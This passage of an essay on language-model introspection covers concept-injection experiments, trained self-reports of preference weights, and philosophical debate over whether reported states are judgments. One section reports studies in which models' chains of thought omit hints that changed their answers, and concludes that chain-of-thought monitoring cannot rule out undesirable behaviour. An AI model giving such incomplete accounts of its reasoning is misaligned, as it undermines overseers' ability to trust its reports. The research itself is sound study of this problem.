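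In tests with 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. So although the model usually failed, its successes weren't lucky guesses.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injected pattern had still influenced its answer. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He also warns that even when the model names the right word, it may invent other details, such as how the thought feels.

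In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it didn't belong, and the model later reported that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before that answer, it reported that it had intended the word. The model apparently consulted its own earlier state, as a defender of direct access would hope, but Lindsey had altered that state. The misleading evidence was inside the agent, whereas in choice-blindness experiments it is a photograph in the participant's hand.

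Other researchers have found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B detected injected concepts. In Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), versions of Qwen and Llama detected many injections across 821 concepts and raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials. But they often guessed the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Training helps a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which specially trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, again without false alarms.

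Dretske thought introspection shows people what they think but not that they think it. The untrained models came closer to the reverse, since they often detected that something was there but misidentified it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detected an injected thought at all. In Lindsey's experiment, a model would get the same score if it noticed only that something was unusual. They therefore added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often classified these cases as injections. The models still couldn't tell these cases from injections when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer.

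This is a good objection to the claim that models recognise injections as injections, but it is less damaging to the claim that they have any self-knowledge. Someone who can tell that her mind is in an odd state, but not whether a drug or bad news caused it, knows something about herself. Singh and colleagues claim only that such experiments haven't established that models introspect, not that models can't. They also couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which were not available to them.

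Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied how much a model must be able to do to pass this kind of test. They gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. They also trained a "probe", a simple statistical classifier, to find the answer from the model's activations. They repeated this with versions of the model saved during its training:

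| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 98.3% | 11.1%, which is chance |
| Released model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could already easily find information about the altered sentence in the model, but the model's answers didn't reflect it. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in a completely untrained network. An alteration seems to leave a trace so obvious that a model could learn to report it without any general ability to examine its own workings. The released model's accuracy also depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered, and fell to 37.7% when they altered a slightly later one.

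*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a wider gap between what happens in a model and what it reports. The researchers induced a "pain state", an internal pattern that changed the model's behaviour. The pattern was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. But when the researchers asked about it, the model reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An internal state can therefore affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports.

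### Reporting how one decides

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models know what influences their choices. To have the right answers in advance, the researchers invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, was shopping for a condo and gave a weight from −100 to 100 to each of five features, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights.

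The models learned to choose as the characters would. In separate sessions, the researchers then asked them how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't look back at their earlier choices, and they couldn't infer the weights from common sense because the weights were random. The correlation between their reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. After the two models practiced reporting on other characters, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The practice also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

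These results are impressive, but accurate reports need not be grounded in the internal states they describe. Training might teach a model to choose high ceilings and, separately, to say that it values them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes this worry to Adam Morris and to Plunkett, who writes with his colleagues that they are agnostic about whether their models introspected. One remedy is to alter internal signals during training, so that a model's reports are correct only if they follow those signals. This kind of training makes ungrounded reports less common, according to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026).

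Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that a model's reports are grounded in what happens inside it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on choices like Macbeth's and measured its reports as it learned. The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

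They then built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that the accurate reports drew on some of the same components as the choices.

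Anyone can apply this test without reading the report, so it would be valuable when nobody can check the report's content. But Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate reporters on the later stage of one model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the test might be detecting some other difference between the two stages. They describe it as a proof of concept in a restricted setting.

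### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps that leads to an answer. Researchers test whether this text reveals what produced the answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C with the hint but not without it, the hint changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the written steps mention the hint.

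According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that models disclosed using one in well under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews several such studies, concludes that models trained to reason step by step are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

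The missing information was often in the model from the start. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes to models' activations before the models had written any reasoning. The probes predicted hint use as accurately as another language model did after reading all the reasoning steps.

These studies show that a factor's absence from written reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't influence the answer. They don't show that the steps are false or that they fail to support the answer. If a model correctly derives option C but doesn't mention that the hint influenced it, its argument is good but its account of how it reached the answer is incomplete. A student checking her homework may need only the argument, but someone who wants to know whether the model would have chosen C without the hint needs an accurate account of what influenced it.

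Sometimes a model does part of its reasoning by writing the text, so the text is neither a separate argument nor a report. Similarly, a person who multiplies two long numbers on paper does the calculation on the page, and changing a digit halfway down changes the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. On other tasks it can be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on an answer. So the steps are probably more trustworthy when the model couldn't solve the problem without them. Even then, they may leave out an influence that acted before the writing began. Chen and colleagues conclude that people who monitor chains of thought can catch some undesirable behaviour but can't rule it out.

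### Whether the reported state is a judgment

The experiments can show that a report carries information about an internal state, but they don't show that the state is a judgment. This is an inference from how the tests work, and the papers don't state it in general form.

In each successful test, an internal state influences the model's report and the report matches the state, but that state need not be a judgment. It could be a hope, a supposition or part of an act. When Lindsey injects "ocean", he gives the model something like a content, with no particular attitude towards it. GPT-4o reports how it weighs ceiling height while playing Macbeth, and an actor can accurately describe his character's preferences without sharing them. Binder and colleagues asked models what they would write, not whether they would take it to be true. As with the woman who hears rain on the roof at night, evidence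 about what is in an agent's mind doesn't settle the agent's attitude towards it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar point about a method for translating a model's activations into English and back. In one experiment, researchers took a translation in which even numbers were rewarded, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and turned the difference into a change in the model's activations. The model's choices changed too. The state they altered could be the model's belief, but it could equally be a representation of the task's instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since each of these would respond to the change in the same way.

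A sceptic who thinks language models make no judgments can therefore accept all the numerical results in these studies. If the sceptic is right, a model's statement "I judged that the answer was C" could depend on some internal state in every case and still be false, because the model made no judgment.

A functionalist, who thinks that a state is a judgment because of its causes and effects, will answer that the sceptic asks too much. On this view, whatever plays the full role of a judgment is one, and researchers can test for parts of that role, such as serving as a premise. The same paper describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the internal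 state functioned at least partly as a premise.

This is a good answer if the role is specific enough to distinguish judging from similar mental acts. The Dallas experiment doesn't rule out supposing. If someone asked the model to *suppose* that Dallas was in California, it might reach "Sacramento" through the same feature. Judging that Dallas is in Texas differs from supposing it because a judgment still counts after the supposition is over, and because people act on what they judge without treating it as conditional.

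A better experiment would present a model with the same claim as an established fact, as a supposition and as a line in a story, and look for an internal difference between the three cases. Researchers could then change only that difference. If the model began to act on a claim it had only been supposing, and its report changed from "I am supposing this" to "I think this is true", a functionalist would have strong evidence that the model was judging and that its report depended on that judgment.

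Other philosophers would still object. Kriegel would ask whether the model had the feeling of taking a stand. Dretske would ask whether the state had the right history, though he allows that learning can supply one, and a model's training is an obvious candidate. Comșa and Shanahan avoid this dispute in how they define introspection. They quote a definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, on which introspection is a process by which a system represents its own current *mental* states and can use the information to control its behaviour. In their own definition they write "internal states" instead, so as not to imply consciousness, which also lets them call a report introspective without deciding whether it is about a judgment.

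For many purposes, a user doesn't need to decide either. If she wants to know whether a hint determined an answer, the model's report only has to depend on the hint's influence. But a model that manages her garden might tell her it has concluded that it will rain, and she might want to know whether it will leave the sprinklers off. A correct report that the thought of rain is somewhere in its activations won't tell her that, because the model might only be supposing that it will rain.
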